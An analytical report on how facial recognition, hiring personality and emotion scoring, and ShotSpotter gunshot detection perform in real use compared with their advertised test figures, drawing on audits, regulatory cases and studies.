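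Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher argue in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* (2025) that near-perfect figures are misleading for street use, where software has to cope with sunglasses, motion blur, bad weather and crowds. They also object that NIST's mugshot tests stop at 12 million faces, while some companies search hundreds of millions from the internet. The evidence that database size has a large effect is weaker. In March 2023 the best algorithm's miss rate rose only from 0.10% to 0.12% when the database grew from 1.6 million mugshots to 12 million. Neurotechnology's rose from 0.26% to 0.65%, so some products do seem to get considerably worse with a larger database. Poor images might also increase the effect.

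Customers choose their own threshold, which can affect the results more than their choice of product. Neurotechnology's 2023 algorithm searched visa photographs for people pictured at kiosks. Without a threshold, it failed to rank the right person first in 5.1% of searches. With a threshold that held false alerts to 0.3%, it missed the right person in 24.1%. NIST considers results without a threshold suitable for detectives, who will look through the candidates themselves. It considers results with a threshold suitable for automated uses such as aircraft boarding, so the 24.1% figure is the relevant one for an airport.

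Thresholds also don't carry over from one product to another. Developers use different scales, and the same number can mean something different in the next version of the same software. NIST warns that a similarity score is not a probability, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two photographs show the same person.

NIST tests the software without the people who use it. Depending on how careful they are, reviewers could remove many false matches or approve them all. Review matters most for poor images. NIST found in 2019 that for at least 5% of images, the software often ranked the right person first but with a score too low to distinguish the match from a false one.

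Finally, a customer may buy a different version from the one NIST tested. In the 2020 results, one of NEC's algorithms was much faster than another but missed twenty times as many people. A vendor that wants quick searches could sell the faster algorithm while advertising the more accurate one. Updates can also change performance. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026) reports that a new version of one company's algorithm ranked 178th on visa and border photographs, while its predecessor ranked 289th.

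### A watchlist example

Suppose a police camera scans 50,000 passers-by, ten of whom are on a watchlist. If the software has a false alert rate of 0.1% and finds 80% of the listed people, it will raise about 50 false alerts and 8 true ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is then about 14%, even though it classifies 99.9% of the faces correctly. If only one of the passers-by were on the watchlist, precision would be below 2%.

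The College of Policing, which issues professional guidance to forces in England and Wales, suggests that the false alert rate should be below 0.1% (1 in 1,000) in most operations. A force could stay just within that limit even if most of its alerts were wrong.

### British tests of live recognition

Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which specialises in measurement, has tested several products that police use. Its first test covered NEC's software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police (NPL, 2023). Both forces knew that the algorithm had done well in NIST's tests but wanted to know how it performed in operation, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023).

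For that test, 401 actors, extras and police cadets walked past police cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, mostly ten times each. The National Physical Laboratory ran the same video through Corsight software that Essex Police uses, and published the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The watchlist contained the participants and about 180,000 police custody photographs. The laboratory then removed the participants from the list and ran the video again, so any match for a participant had to be false.

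At a threshold of 55, which police have used, recall was 89%. The laboratory estimates a false alert rate of 1 in 5,700 for a watchlist of 18,000 photographs and 1 in 57,000 for a watchlist of 1,800. Raising the threshold from 45 to 63 removed all the false alerts but lowered recall from 94% to 83%.

The estimated false alert rates are uncertain because they are based on only seven false alerts. The software raised these in nearly 4,000 walks at threshold 55, a rate of 0.17%, and the laboratory divided that rate by ten and by a hundred to allow for shorter watchlists. The true rate could plausibly be two and a half times as high, or close to zero. Only three people set off the seven alerts, and the group averages imply that one woman set off five of them. False alerts can evidently cluster on people who resemble someone on the watchlist, and such a person might be stopped repeatedly.

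Researchers at the University of Cambridge tested the same company's software in live use between January and June 2025. They had 188 actors walk past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that, at the same threshold of 55, the system found only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist but very rarely picked the wrong person.

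The cause of the gap between 89% and 50.7% is unclear. The NPL filmed only on bright, sunny days and asked participants not to look down at their phones. But recall in its test varied only from 84% to 93% between days, so light and location would have to matter much more in Chelmsford to explain the whole gap. Camera position, software version or the force's settings may also have contributed. For Essex, the Cambridge figure is the better guide because it comes from the force's own equipment on its own streets.

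These results change the watchlist example considerably. The table keeps the 50,000 passers-by and the ten listed people.

| Assumed performance | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% recall, 1 false alert in 1,000 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| NPL, watchlist of 18,000 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| NPL, watchlist of 1,800 | 9 | 1 | 91% |
| Cambridge recall, NPL false alerts for a watchlist of 1,800 | 5 | 1 | 85% |

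A police force that shortens its watchlist gets far fewer false alerts, though normally fewer people in the crowd will be on the list too. In the last row, most alerts are correct, but the system misses half of the wanted people who walk past.

### What police forces report

Older deployments resembled the first row of the table. University of Essex researchers observed six Metropolitan Police trials and could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct, a precision of 19%. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports that the force attacked the findings. The headline "81 per cent inaccurate" figure was the share of alerts that were wrong or unconfirmed. The share of all passers-by wrongly flagged would have been far smaller, so supporters and critics could cite different figures that were both accurate.

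The latest figures from Essex are much better. Since resuming deployments in 2026, the force has scanned faces on 22 occasions. It reported 353,000 attempted matches, 173 alerts, 143 interventions and 57 arrests, with no false alerts, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. If each attempted match was one passer-by, the NPL's rates would predict about 62 false alerts with a watchlist of 18,000 and about six with a watchlist of 1,800.

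Several factors could explain this. The force may have used shorter watchlists or a higher threshold. Essex is also mostly White, and no White participant set off a false alert in the NPL test at a threshold of 50 or above. Police figures also depend on officers' own checks, and 30 of the alerts led to no intervention.

The evidence mostly supports the claim by supporters of live recognition that better algorithms and stricter thresholds have brought results in use closer to laboratory results, at least for false alerts. It doesn't support that claim for missed people, because stricter thresholds lower recall and deployment figures can't measure it. If recall in Essex was still about 50%, roughly 170 more people on the watchlist passed the cameras without an alert. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, says the Cambridge researchers also found no noticeable effect on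 crime.

Essex Police also relied on evidence that didn't apply to its software. Its equality assessment (2026) lists NIST and Department of Homeland Security results from July 2022, which the supplier provided during procurement. Campaigners noticed that the force planned to set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" to treat different groups equally, but the NPL had arrived at that figure for NEC's software, not Corsight's. By October 2024, months before the Cambridge tests began, the force was already using the system and had a false alert to investigate. It stopped deployments after receiving the Cambridge report and waited for the NPL's.

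### Differences between groups of people

Concern about unequal error rates grew after Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The highest error rate was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. These results are out of date because the study tested old versions, and it did not test whether software could recognise an individual. In December 2019 NIST published a study of nearly 200 face recognition algorithms, described on its *Face Technology Evaluations* page, and it now publishes error rates by sex and region of birth for each algorithm.

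Those rates still vary widely. NIST's 2025 examples include a false alert rate about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. Part of the difference arises because the test database contains more than three times as many East Asian women, which gives each of them more chances of a false match. In another example, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women. Large differences are therefore avoidable, and a buyer can look for a product without them.

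British police used one important system for years without such a check. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software that forces use to search the Police National Database for people in photographs. Without a threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, though the images were of far better quality than typical surveillance stills. With a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects, 5.5% for Black subjects and 9.9% for Black women. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software missed 8% of the people it should have found.

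In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the data protection regulator, complains that nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular meetings with the Home Office and police. According to the Home Office's *Summary* of the test, manual checks already reduced the risk of investigating the wrong person, and the department has bought a replacement that can be used at settings that show no significant differences between groups. According to its *Summary* (2025) of a separate test, the Home Office also had the NPL evaluate an IDEMIA algorithm before using it in a planned national matching service.

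A finding of "no significant difference" can mean that a test produced too few errors to detect one. Essex Police (2026) told the public that the NPL had found Corsight's software equitable at thresholds of 55, 60 and 65. The NPL did conclude this, but it also noted that seven false alerts were too few to reveal a difference at 55. At threshold 50, where there were 21 false alerts, the rate with the full watchlist was 1.7% for Black participants, 0.2% for Asian participants and zero for White participants. This difference may well persist at 55.

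### Rite Aid and IntelliVision

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that the system had "generated thousands of false-positive matches" and that staff had followed customers, searched them or told them to leave. The FTC said Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had put poor-quality pictures on the watchlist and had not kept track of wrong alerts. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

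Rite Aid could not have answered the complaint with a good benchmark score, because the company controlled the pictures, the staff and the response to each alert. The other FTC case concerned a seller, IntelliVision, which advertised face recognition software with no gender or racial bias. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no adequate evidence for this claim, and that it had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people rather than the millions of faces it advertised. The final order, in January 2025, bars the company from making claims about accuracy or bias without reliable testing. NIST had tested IntelliVision's algorithms, so the FTC could compare the advertising with public results, which it could not have done for most audience segments.

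### Wrongful arrests

A detective who searches a database for a face usually asks for the most similar photographs without setting a minimum similarity score, so the software always returns somebody, even if the culprit isn't in the database. Suppose the culprit is in the database in half of all searches, and the software ranks the right person first in 95% of those. The top candidate will then be the culprit in only 47.5% of all searches. That candidate is worth investigating, but the match alone is weak evidence.

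In 2023 police arrested a Florida man named Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, after facial recognition software matched a picture of the suspect to his photograph. Dillon told officers he had been more than 300 miles away, and the authorities eventually cleared him. In June 2026 he joined a lawsuit that accuses the police of letting an "error-prone" system "stand in for an investigation", according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

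A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail after a false facial recognition match sued in September 2026. She alleges that police in North Dakota treated the match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, without corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*).

Courts have yet to rule on these claims, but each involves two separate errors. The software suggested the wrong person, as any product sometimes will, especially when the picture is poor. The police then allegedly failed to check the suggestion against independent evidence. A more accurate algorithm would make the first error rarer, but it might also make officers less inclined to check. Asking a witness whether the candidate looks like the culprit is a weak check, because the software chose that person for the resemblance. Phone records, receipts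 or travel records would be better because they do not depend on appearance.

CBS News counts more than a dozen US arrests of this kind in recent years. That is probably a small number compared with the searches police run, but there seems to be no national record of how many searches they run or how often the leading candidate is innocent. Without those figures, nobody can calculate a real-world error rate to compare with NIST's.

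## Personality and emotion scores sold to employers

No official record shows how conscientious a job applicant is or how nervous they felt in an interview. Psychologists disagree about whether personality tests belong in hiring and whether a face reveals emotion. A product can therefore fail even if its software works perfectly, because what it claims to detect may not be there. The best recent evidence is for products that score what applicants say rather than how they look.

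### What vendors infer and from what

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the websites of 18 companies that sold algorithmic assessments of job applicants in April 2019. Eleven used questions, six analysed video interviews and six used games; several offered more than one format. Some companies reported separate scores for traits such as leadership or "grit". One company, 8 and Above, profiled more than 60 traits from a video, and its sample profile came from a 30-second recording.

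Many vendors also sell a single "fit" score, which could measure quite different things for two customers of the same vendor. Eight of the 18 built their assessments from data on the customer's own employees and let the customer decide what to predict, such as sales, performance reviews or how long people stay. Others combined several trait scores using a formula tailored to the job.

Video products can use an applicant's words, voice (such as pitch and pace) and facial expressions, according to *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*. Humantic AI and Crystal infer personality from a résumé or LinkedIn profile, so the applicant doesn't have to take a test. Employers can use them to rank applicants by how closely they resemble an "ideal candidate".

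### What work psychologists require of a test

Work psychologists expect a selection test to give the same person similar scores each time, agree with other measures of the same trait, and predict job performance. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, their professional body in the United States, holds AI tests to the same standards as traditional ones in its published guidance.

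The first requirement, reliability, is usually expressed as a correlation. A correlation of 1 between two sets of scores means they match perfectly, and 0 means one doesn't help predict the other. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, cite a standard textbook in which 0.80 is acceptable for comparing groups, but decisions about individuals require at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95.

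A test can be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent scores, and still measure the wrong thing. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who worked on the same paper, found that one automated phone interview gave scores for competence in English to a candidate who spoke only German or Chinese.

Psychologists questioned whether personality tests met the third requirement long before AI. A 1965 review found little evidence that the tests predicted job performance, and several later reviews agreed. Many psychologists came to view them more favourably in the 1990s with the Big Five model, which describes people by their openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Others still think these traits predict performance too weakly to be much use in hiring.

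Inferring personality from a résumé introduces error, which further weakens personality's already weak correlation with job performance. Suppose an inferred score has a correlation of 0.5 with actual conscientiousness, and conscientiousness has a correlation of 0.2 with job performance. If the score carries no other information about performance, its correlation with performance is only 0.1 (0.5 × 0.2).

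Only 5 of the 18 vendors in Raghavan and colleagues' review disclosed anything about validation, and two of those, ActiView and Plum.io, only claimed to have done it. Koru gave some description of its validation, pymetrics provided a small case study, and Good&Co provided several studies. Good&Co's studies covered its personality measures but not the algorithm that recommended people for "culture fit". The researchers didn't request sales demonstrations, so customers may have seen more. The count is more than seven years old, and today's vendors may disclose more or less.

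### The audit of Humantic AI and Crystal

Rhea and colleagues tested two personality products between November 2020 and September 2021. At the time, Humantic AI advertised 80% to 100% accuracy and Crystal advertised 80%, but neither explained its testing in any detail. Both gave scores on DiSC, a personality model with four traits: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. The DiSC website recommends against using these scores to screen job applicants.

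The team recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University and ran their résumés and LinkedIn profiles through both products. They then changed one thing, such as the file format, and compared each person's scores. The table shows the range of correlations across traits, including the Big Five for Humantic AI.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but scored again a month later | Identical scores | 0.96 to 0.998 |
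| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn profile used instead of résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | As low as 0.09 |
| LinkedIn link added to résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

Crystal gave two people steadiness scores of around 30 for their plain-text résumés and around 60 for PDFs of the same résumés. For two others, the PDF score was about half the plain-text score.

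Humantic AI handled file formats well. But if a résumé contained both an email address and a link to a LinkedIn profile, the product stored the connection and gave the same personality score whenever that address appeared again, even on an otherwise blank page. After the researchers submitted a résumé containing words such as "sneaky" and "adversarial", the score for the linked LinkedIn profile also changed.

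Humantic AI scored the résumés with and without links about four months apart, so a software update could explain part of the difference. People may also have rewritten their LinkedIn profiles over the months, though their personalities probably changed much less than the scores did. The best evidence comes from Crystal, which scored people's résumés and LinkedIn profiles differently even though the team tested both on the same day.

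Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product was a valid test for high-stakes decisions. That seems right for ranking applicants, because both products let an employer compare one person's résumé with another person's LinkedIn profile. But low reliability doesn't prove that a score has no predictive value. In standard test theory, a score's correlation with anything else can be as high as the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.25 would still allow a correlation of 0.5 with job performance. The audit didn't compare the scores with job performance or with a conventional personality test. It tested the products as they were in 2021, on a narrow group of students.

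### The dispute over reading emotion from faces

The scientific case for emotion recognition goes back to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who from the 1960s showed photographs of faces to people in several countries. Most of them matched the same faces to the same emotions, and Ekman concluded that a few basic emotions, such as anger, fear and happiness, have universal expressions. Developers can apply this idea by training software on faces that people have labelled "angry" or "happy". The labels used as ground truth record what observers thought a face showed, which may not be what the person felt.

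In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists reviewed the evidence on whether facial expressions reliably indicate emotions. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But expressions varied greatly between cultures, situations and even people in the same situation, and a scowl often meant something other than anger.

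Barrett told The Verge in 2019 that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. If so, software that detected every scowl and treated each one as anger would miss anger more than 70% of the time. It would also mistake scowls from concentration or a headache for anger.

Defenders of basic emotions think older studies understate how informative expressions are because they used posed photographs and only six categories. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues used machine learning to study six million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to appear in similar situations around the world. This is good evidence that facial expressions are not arbitrary. But the study linked expressions to situations, not to what each person felt, and a pattern across millions of videos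 may be weak evidence about one applicant who is trying to look enthusiastic.

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, go further than Barrett. They describe some tasks as conceptually impossible because the data have no plausible connection to the target, and they include criticism of emotion detection under that heading. The description fits another of their examples, software that supposedly recognises criminals by their faces. It seems too strong for emotion, since both sides of the dispute accept that expressions and feelings are connected more often than by chance. The two sides disagree over whether the connection is strong enough to judge an individual.

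Some sellers have retreated from claiming that they can detect emotions. Microsoft withdrew its emotion recognition feature in 2022, citing a lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are. Hume AI, which Cowen founded, tells customers that its scores measure expressions and are not a direct reading of what someone is experiencing. This narrower claim is much easier to test, because trained observers can code facial movements and check whether they agree. But a count of smiles is of little use to employers unless they treat it as a sign of something like friendliness or enthusiasm, which means they make the disputed inference instead of the vendor.

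### The European ban

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Mukundan and colleagues note that the scientific justification for the ban is in Recital 44, part of the law's explanatory introduction. According to the recital, expressions vary across cultures, across situations and even within one person. It lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as shortcomings of emotion recognition, which are essentially the three issues that Barrett's team asked about.

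The EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, it protects job applicants as well as employees but doesn't cover emotions inferred from written text. Software may also record an obvious expression such as a smile, as long as nobody uses it to infer an emotion. An employer can therefore buy a personality score based on a résumé or an interview transcript, subject to the Act's other duties.

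### Interviews scored on words alone

HireVue, a large American seller of video interviews, gave up facial analysis before the European ban. In 2019 its chief psychologist told the Washington Post that facial movements could make up 29% of an applicant's score. The same year, a privacy group complained about the company to the FTC. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing faces, saying that for most jobs the visual data correlated far less with performance than the rest of the assessment did. If so, some earlier applicants gained or lost points for facial movements that added little to the prediction.

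The evidence for scoring the content of interviews is better. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, a 2024 study whose lead author worked at HireVue, used real applicants and employers' own performance data. It reports an average correlation of 0.24 between the scores and job performance in five organisations. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 58% of the people in the top half by score would also be in the top half by performance, compared with 50% if the employer chose at random. That improvement could be valuable to a company that hires thousands of people, but the scores are a weak basis for judging any one applicant.

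The same study calls its test-retest reliability of 0.72 good, though this is well below the 0.90 that Rhea and colleagues consider the minimum for decisions about individuals. The scores also distinguished poorly between skills. Their average correlation was 0.66 with measures of the same competency and 0.58 with measures of different ones, so they may partly reflect a general impression of how well somebody interviews. *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments* reports a similar problem. A language model scored written answers from 117 people for collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking, and the four scores were substantially correlated. Separate leadership and teamwork scores may therefore give an employer much the same information.

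*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable independent comparison with human judgement. The researchers advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI product both scored 1,019 recorded interviews. The product analysed only the transcripts, not faces or voices. About a year later, the researchers checked the applicants' LinkedIn profiles.

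Applicants with higher AI scores were more likely to have found a new job or role. The chance was about 51% for applicants one standard deviation above the average score and about 37% for those one standard deviation below it. The recruiters' scores were less predictive, with chances of about 48% and 40%. When the researchers put both scores in the same model, the recruiters' scores added almost nothing, although the difference between the two was only weakly significant. The AI scores also predicted which unemployed applicants found work and who held senior positions, while the recruiters' scores predicted neither.

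Avery and colleagues suggest that the recruiters let an applicant's first answer influence how they scored the others. Recruiters' scores for later questions correlated above 0.80 with their score for the first, compared with about 0.5 for the AI. This might explain how software trained on expert ratings could do better than experts.

Although the AI scores did better than the recruiters' scores, they explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job, compared with less than 1% for the recruiters. Finding a job is also a rough proxy for job performance, since people who interview well tend to get hired whether or not they work well. The results cover only people who agreed to be interviewed this way. About 40% of those invited to a recorded interview completed it, whereas 85% of applicants in a group with no interview confirmed that they were still interested.

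Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, had better data on what happened after hiring, but they tested AI interviewers rather than personality or emotion scores. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and made the decision. Of the applicants interviewed by AI, 9.73% received offers, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a person. Applicants interviewed by AI were also 17% more likely to be hired and still employed after a month. The revised paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), adds that the productivity of the people hired did not fall.

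The AI in this experiment asked questions but did not score anyone, so the results support automated interviewing rather than automated judgement. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment firm after the study ended.

In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI's assessment helps recruiters choose candidates. All 1,108 applicants in their first experiment completed an AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the resulting report, which rated technical skills. Candidates picked with the report passed a final interview 46% of the time, compared with 29% for those picked without it. The hiring manager did not know which candidates had been picked with the report. The true gain could plausibly be from about 1 to 34 percentage points. Two of the researchers were affiliated with the vendor.

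Aka and colleagues observed how applicants did in the final interview, but not how they performed in the job. In their second experiment, they checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles after five months. Of the applicants who passed the AI interview, 23% reported a new job, compared with 21% of those who failed. The figure was 41% for shortlisted candidates, but recruiters had helped choose that group.

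There is less evidence of this kind for language models that read résumés. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, created pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, picked the better candidate in 96% of pairs, but many of the models scored below 95%. Models also often chose between two equally qualified candidates even when they could declare a tie. Newer models probably do better. But the candidates were invented, so even a perfect score would show only that a model can compare lists of qualifications, not that it can find people who will do the job well.

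### Why a bias audit does not validate a score

Vendors have said more about bias than about validity. In Raghavan and colleagues' review, 15 of the 18 vendors mentioned bias, and 7 discussed their own assessments' compliance or effect on different groups. The usual test is the US four-fifths rule, under which an employer may be at legal risk if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. For example, if 50% of men pass, at least 40% of women should.

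A program that gave each applicant a random number would measure nothing about them, but it would usually pass the four-fifths rule if enough people applied, because every group would have the same chance of selection. Raji and colleagues point out that audits of hiring products concentrate on this rule and rarely mention validation, as if the product were already known to work.

Under US federal guidelines, an employer needs to validate a selection procedure only if the procedure affects groups unequally. Raghavan and colleagues explain that if a vendor removes the difference in selection rates, the employer no longer has a legal need for a rigorous validation study, though it may still ask for one.

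A score can also fail a bias test and still predict better than one that passes. In Avery and colleagues' experiment, men made up 59% of the people interviewed, 42% of the AI's top tenth and 63% of the recruiters' top tenth. If all three jobs are treated as one pool, the AI's shortlist would fail the four-fifths rule, because the AI selected men at about half the rate of women, while the recruiters' shortlist would pass. Yet the AI's scores better predicted who found work. An employer would need to know how well the men and women on each list did the job to decide whether the AI's higher selection rate for women was a bias or a correction of the recruiters' bias.

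## Gunshot detectors, weapons scanners and number plate readers

Whether somebody fired a gun or drove past in a stolen car is a matter of fact, unlike whether a job applicant has "grit", but the people who respond to an alarm often can't establish it. Police officers who find an empty street after a gunshot alert don't know whether the detector picked up a shooting or a firework. Somebody has to decide how to count that alert, and the product's advertised accuracy can depend more on this decision than on how well the product works.

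### How ShotSpotter detects gunfire

In 2021, more than 100 US cities had ShotSpotter, an acoustic gunshot detector. Its seller, now called SoundThinking, was formerly also called ShotSpotter. The company places microphones around a neighbourhood, and software picks out bangs that resemble gunfire. Each bang reaches the microphones at slightly different times, and the software uses those differences and the direction of the sound to calculate where it came from.

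An employee at one of the company's review centres then listens to the recording, looks at the shape of the sound wave and decides whether to alert the police. The whole process should take less than a minute. Reviewers dismiss most of the sounds, according to the New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. Their decisions involve considerable judgement. The Associated Press reported on a confidential manual whose criteria include whether the audio pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree".

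### Where the 97% figure comes from

SoundThinking advertises that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. The company commissioned the consultancy Edgeworth Economics to check these figures, and the resulting *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) confirmed them. It gives an accuracy of 97.63% and a false positive rate of 0.36% for 2022, when police received 270,367 alerts. At that rate, just under 1,000 of the alerts would be false positives.

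This count includes an error only if a police force reports it and the company agrees that it happened, so an alert that nobody complains about counts as correct. The consultancy checked the company's records and arithmetic, but the data it used did not include recordings or evidence from the scenes.

Most of the errors in the count were shootings that ShotSpotter missed, dismissed or placed more than 25 metres from the right spot. Police can report a missed shooting only if they learn about it some other way. The audit cites research that 88% of gunfire goes unreported, which supports the case for buying a detector. If that figure is right, most of the shootings that ShotSpotter misses would also go unreported.

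Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) considered whether some clients report too few errors. When the consultancy removed the tenth of clients that reported the least, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. This is reassuring only if the other clients report most of the errors they encounter. If nearly every police force fails to report an error when its officers find nothing at the scene, removing the tenth that report the least will hardly change the result.

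In *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), a reply to a group that campaigns on policing, SoundThinking denies both that the audit is unreliable and that the company has never published results from validation testing. But on its web page *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system*, it answers the question about testing for false alerts with the 0.5% figure, which is a tally of accepted complaints. Testing for false alerts would require setting off fireworks and other loud noises near the microphones and counting how many led to an alert.

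### What Chicago and New York found

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), a report by the city's Office of Inspector General, covers the 50,176 alerts to which the city sent officers between January 2020 and May 2021. The city had recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them. Officers found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 10.9% of the alerts with a recorded outcome and 9.1% of all 50,176.

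"Evidence of a gun crime" is only a rough proxy for gunfire. Some of the 4,556 cases are for illegal gun possession, which doesn't prove that anybody fired. The count also leaves out 766 reports of damage to vehicles or property, some of which may have been bullet holes. Adding all 766 would raise the share from 10.9% to 12.7%.

In New York, the comptroller's auditors sampled eight months of gunshot alerts from 2022 and 2023 and found that police had confirmed between 8% and 20% of each month's alerts as shootings. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122, judged 47 to be unfounded (firecrackers, for example) and could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings. Investigating the alerts they didn't confirm took about 427 hours of officer time if one officer went to each, or twice that if two did.

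Even the 47 unfounded alerts are hard to reconcile with the company's figure. They made up 5% of the month's alerts, about 14 times the 0.36% rate in the national audit. One month in one city can't refute a national average, but the gap suggests that police don't report every alert they consider false, or that the company rejects many of their reports.

New York's contract with the company used yet another measure:

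performance = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

In February 2022, police in Manhattan received 105 ShotSpotter alerts and told the company about 25 shootings it had missed and 5 it had wrongly dismissed. The score was 105 out of 135, or 78%, well below the contract's target of 90%. False alerts raise this score because every alert counts as a success. If ShotSpotter had sent another 200 alerts that month, all for fireworks, it would have scored 91% and met the target.

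The two ways of counting can rank the same months in opposite orders. The auditors picked July 2022 because it had the lowest contract score of the financial year, but of the eight months they sampled, it had the highest share of alerts confirmed as shootings. In June 2023, police confirmed only 13% of alerts, while the contract score was above 90% in all five boroughs.

### What police can know about an unconfirmed alert

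The company's supporters reply that an alert can be right even if officers find nothing. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* calls it "baseless and misleading" to measure accuracy by the lack of a police report. New York's police make a similar argument and add that later investigation may confirm some alerts, but they don't track how many.

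The reply is correct, though incomplete. Somebody who fires into the air and drives away may leave no victim or bullet hole, and a revolver doesn't eject its casings. But a firework that triggered an alert would also leave no such evidence. The records don't establish the true figure, and anyone who quotes a single number has made an assumption about the unconfirmed alerts. The table applies four assumptions to New York's 940 alerts from June 2023.

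| Treatment of the 771 unconfirmed alerts | Alerts that count as correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 893 of 940 | 95% |
| Left out | 122 of 169 | 72% |
| Half correct | about 508 of 940 | 54% |
| All wrong | 122 of 940 | 13% |

If police classified the other alerts correctly, precision in that month was between 13% and 95%. The top row uses nearly the same rule as the company's 97% figure, and critics who describe all unconfirmed alerts as false use the rule in the bottom row. Chicago's records don't even give a useful upper limit, because about 70% of the alerts with an outcome have a code for "other police service", which doesn't show whether the officers thought there had been a real shooting.

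Narrowing the range requires knowing how often officers find evidence after a real shooting. If they find it half the time, New York's 122 confirmed alerts imply about 244 real shootings and a precision of 26%. If they find it a fifth of the time, precision is 65%. The 95% in the top row would be right only if officers found no evidence after 86% of real shootings.

The unconfirmed alerts could be real gunfire, but the usual evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A 911 emergency call about a shooting was enough for New York police to confirm an alert, and 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings had such a call. If all the unconfirmed alerts were real too, only about 10% of gunfire in the covered areas led to a call. This is close to the 12% in the Washington, DC, study behind the claim that 88% of gunfire goes unreported. But that study used ShotSpotter's own data to count gunshots, so any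 false alerts would have been counted as unreported gunfire. The study therefore can't show that unconfirmed alerts are real.

Better evidence would not be difficult to collect. The company keeps the recordings, so independent acoustics experts could listen to a random sample of unconfirmed alerts mixed with known gunshots and fireworks, without being told which was which. Police could also check street camera footage for a sample of alerts.

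Some of the system's benefits can be measured without settling the dispute. In June 2023, 33 of the confirmed shootings in New York had no 911 call, which is one such shooting for every 28 alerts. Police also reached the scene 1 minute and 38 seconds faster after an alert than after a call about shots outdoors. A city could reasonably decide that these benefits are worth the officers' time, especially if an alert saves a victim who would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

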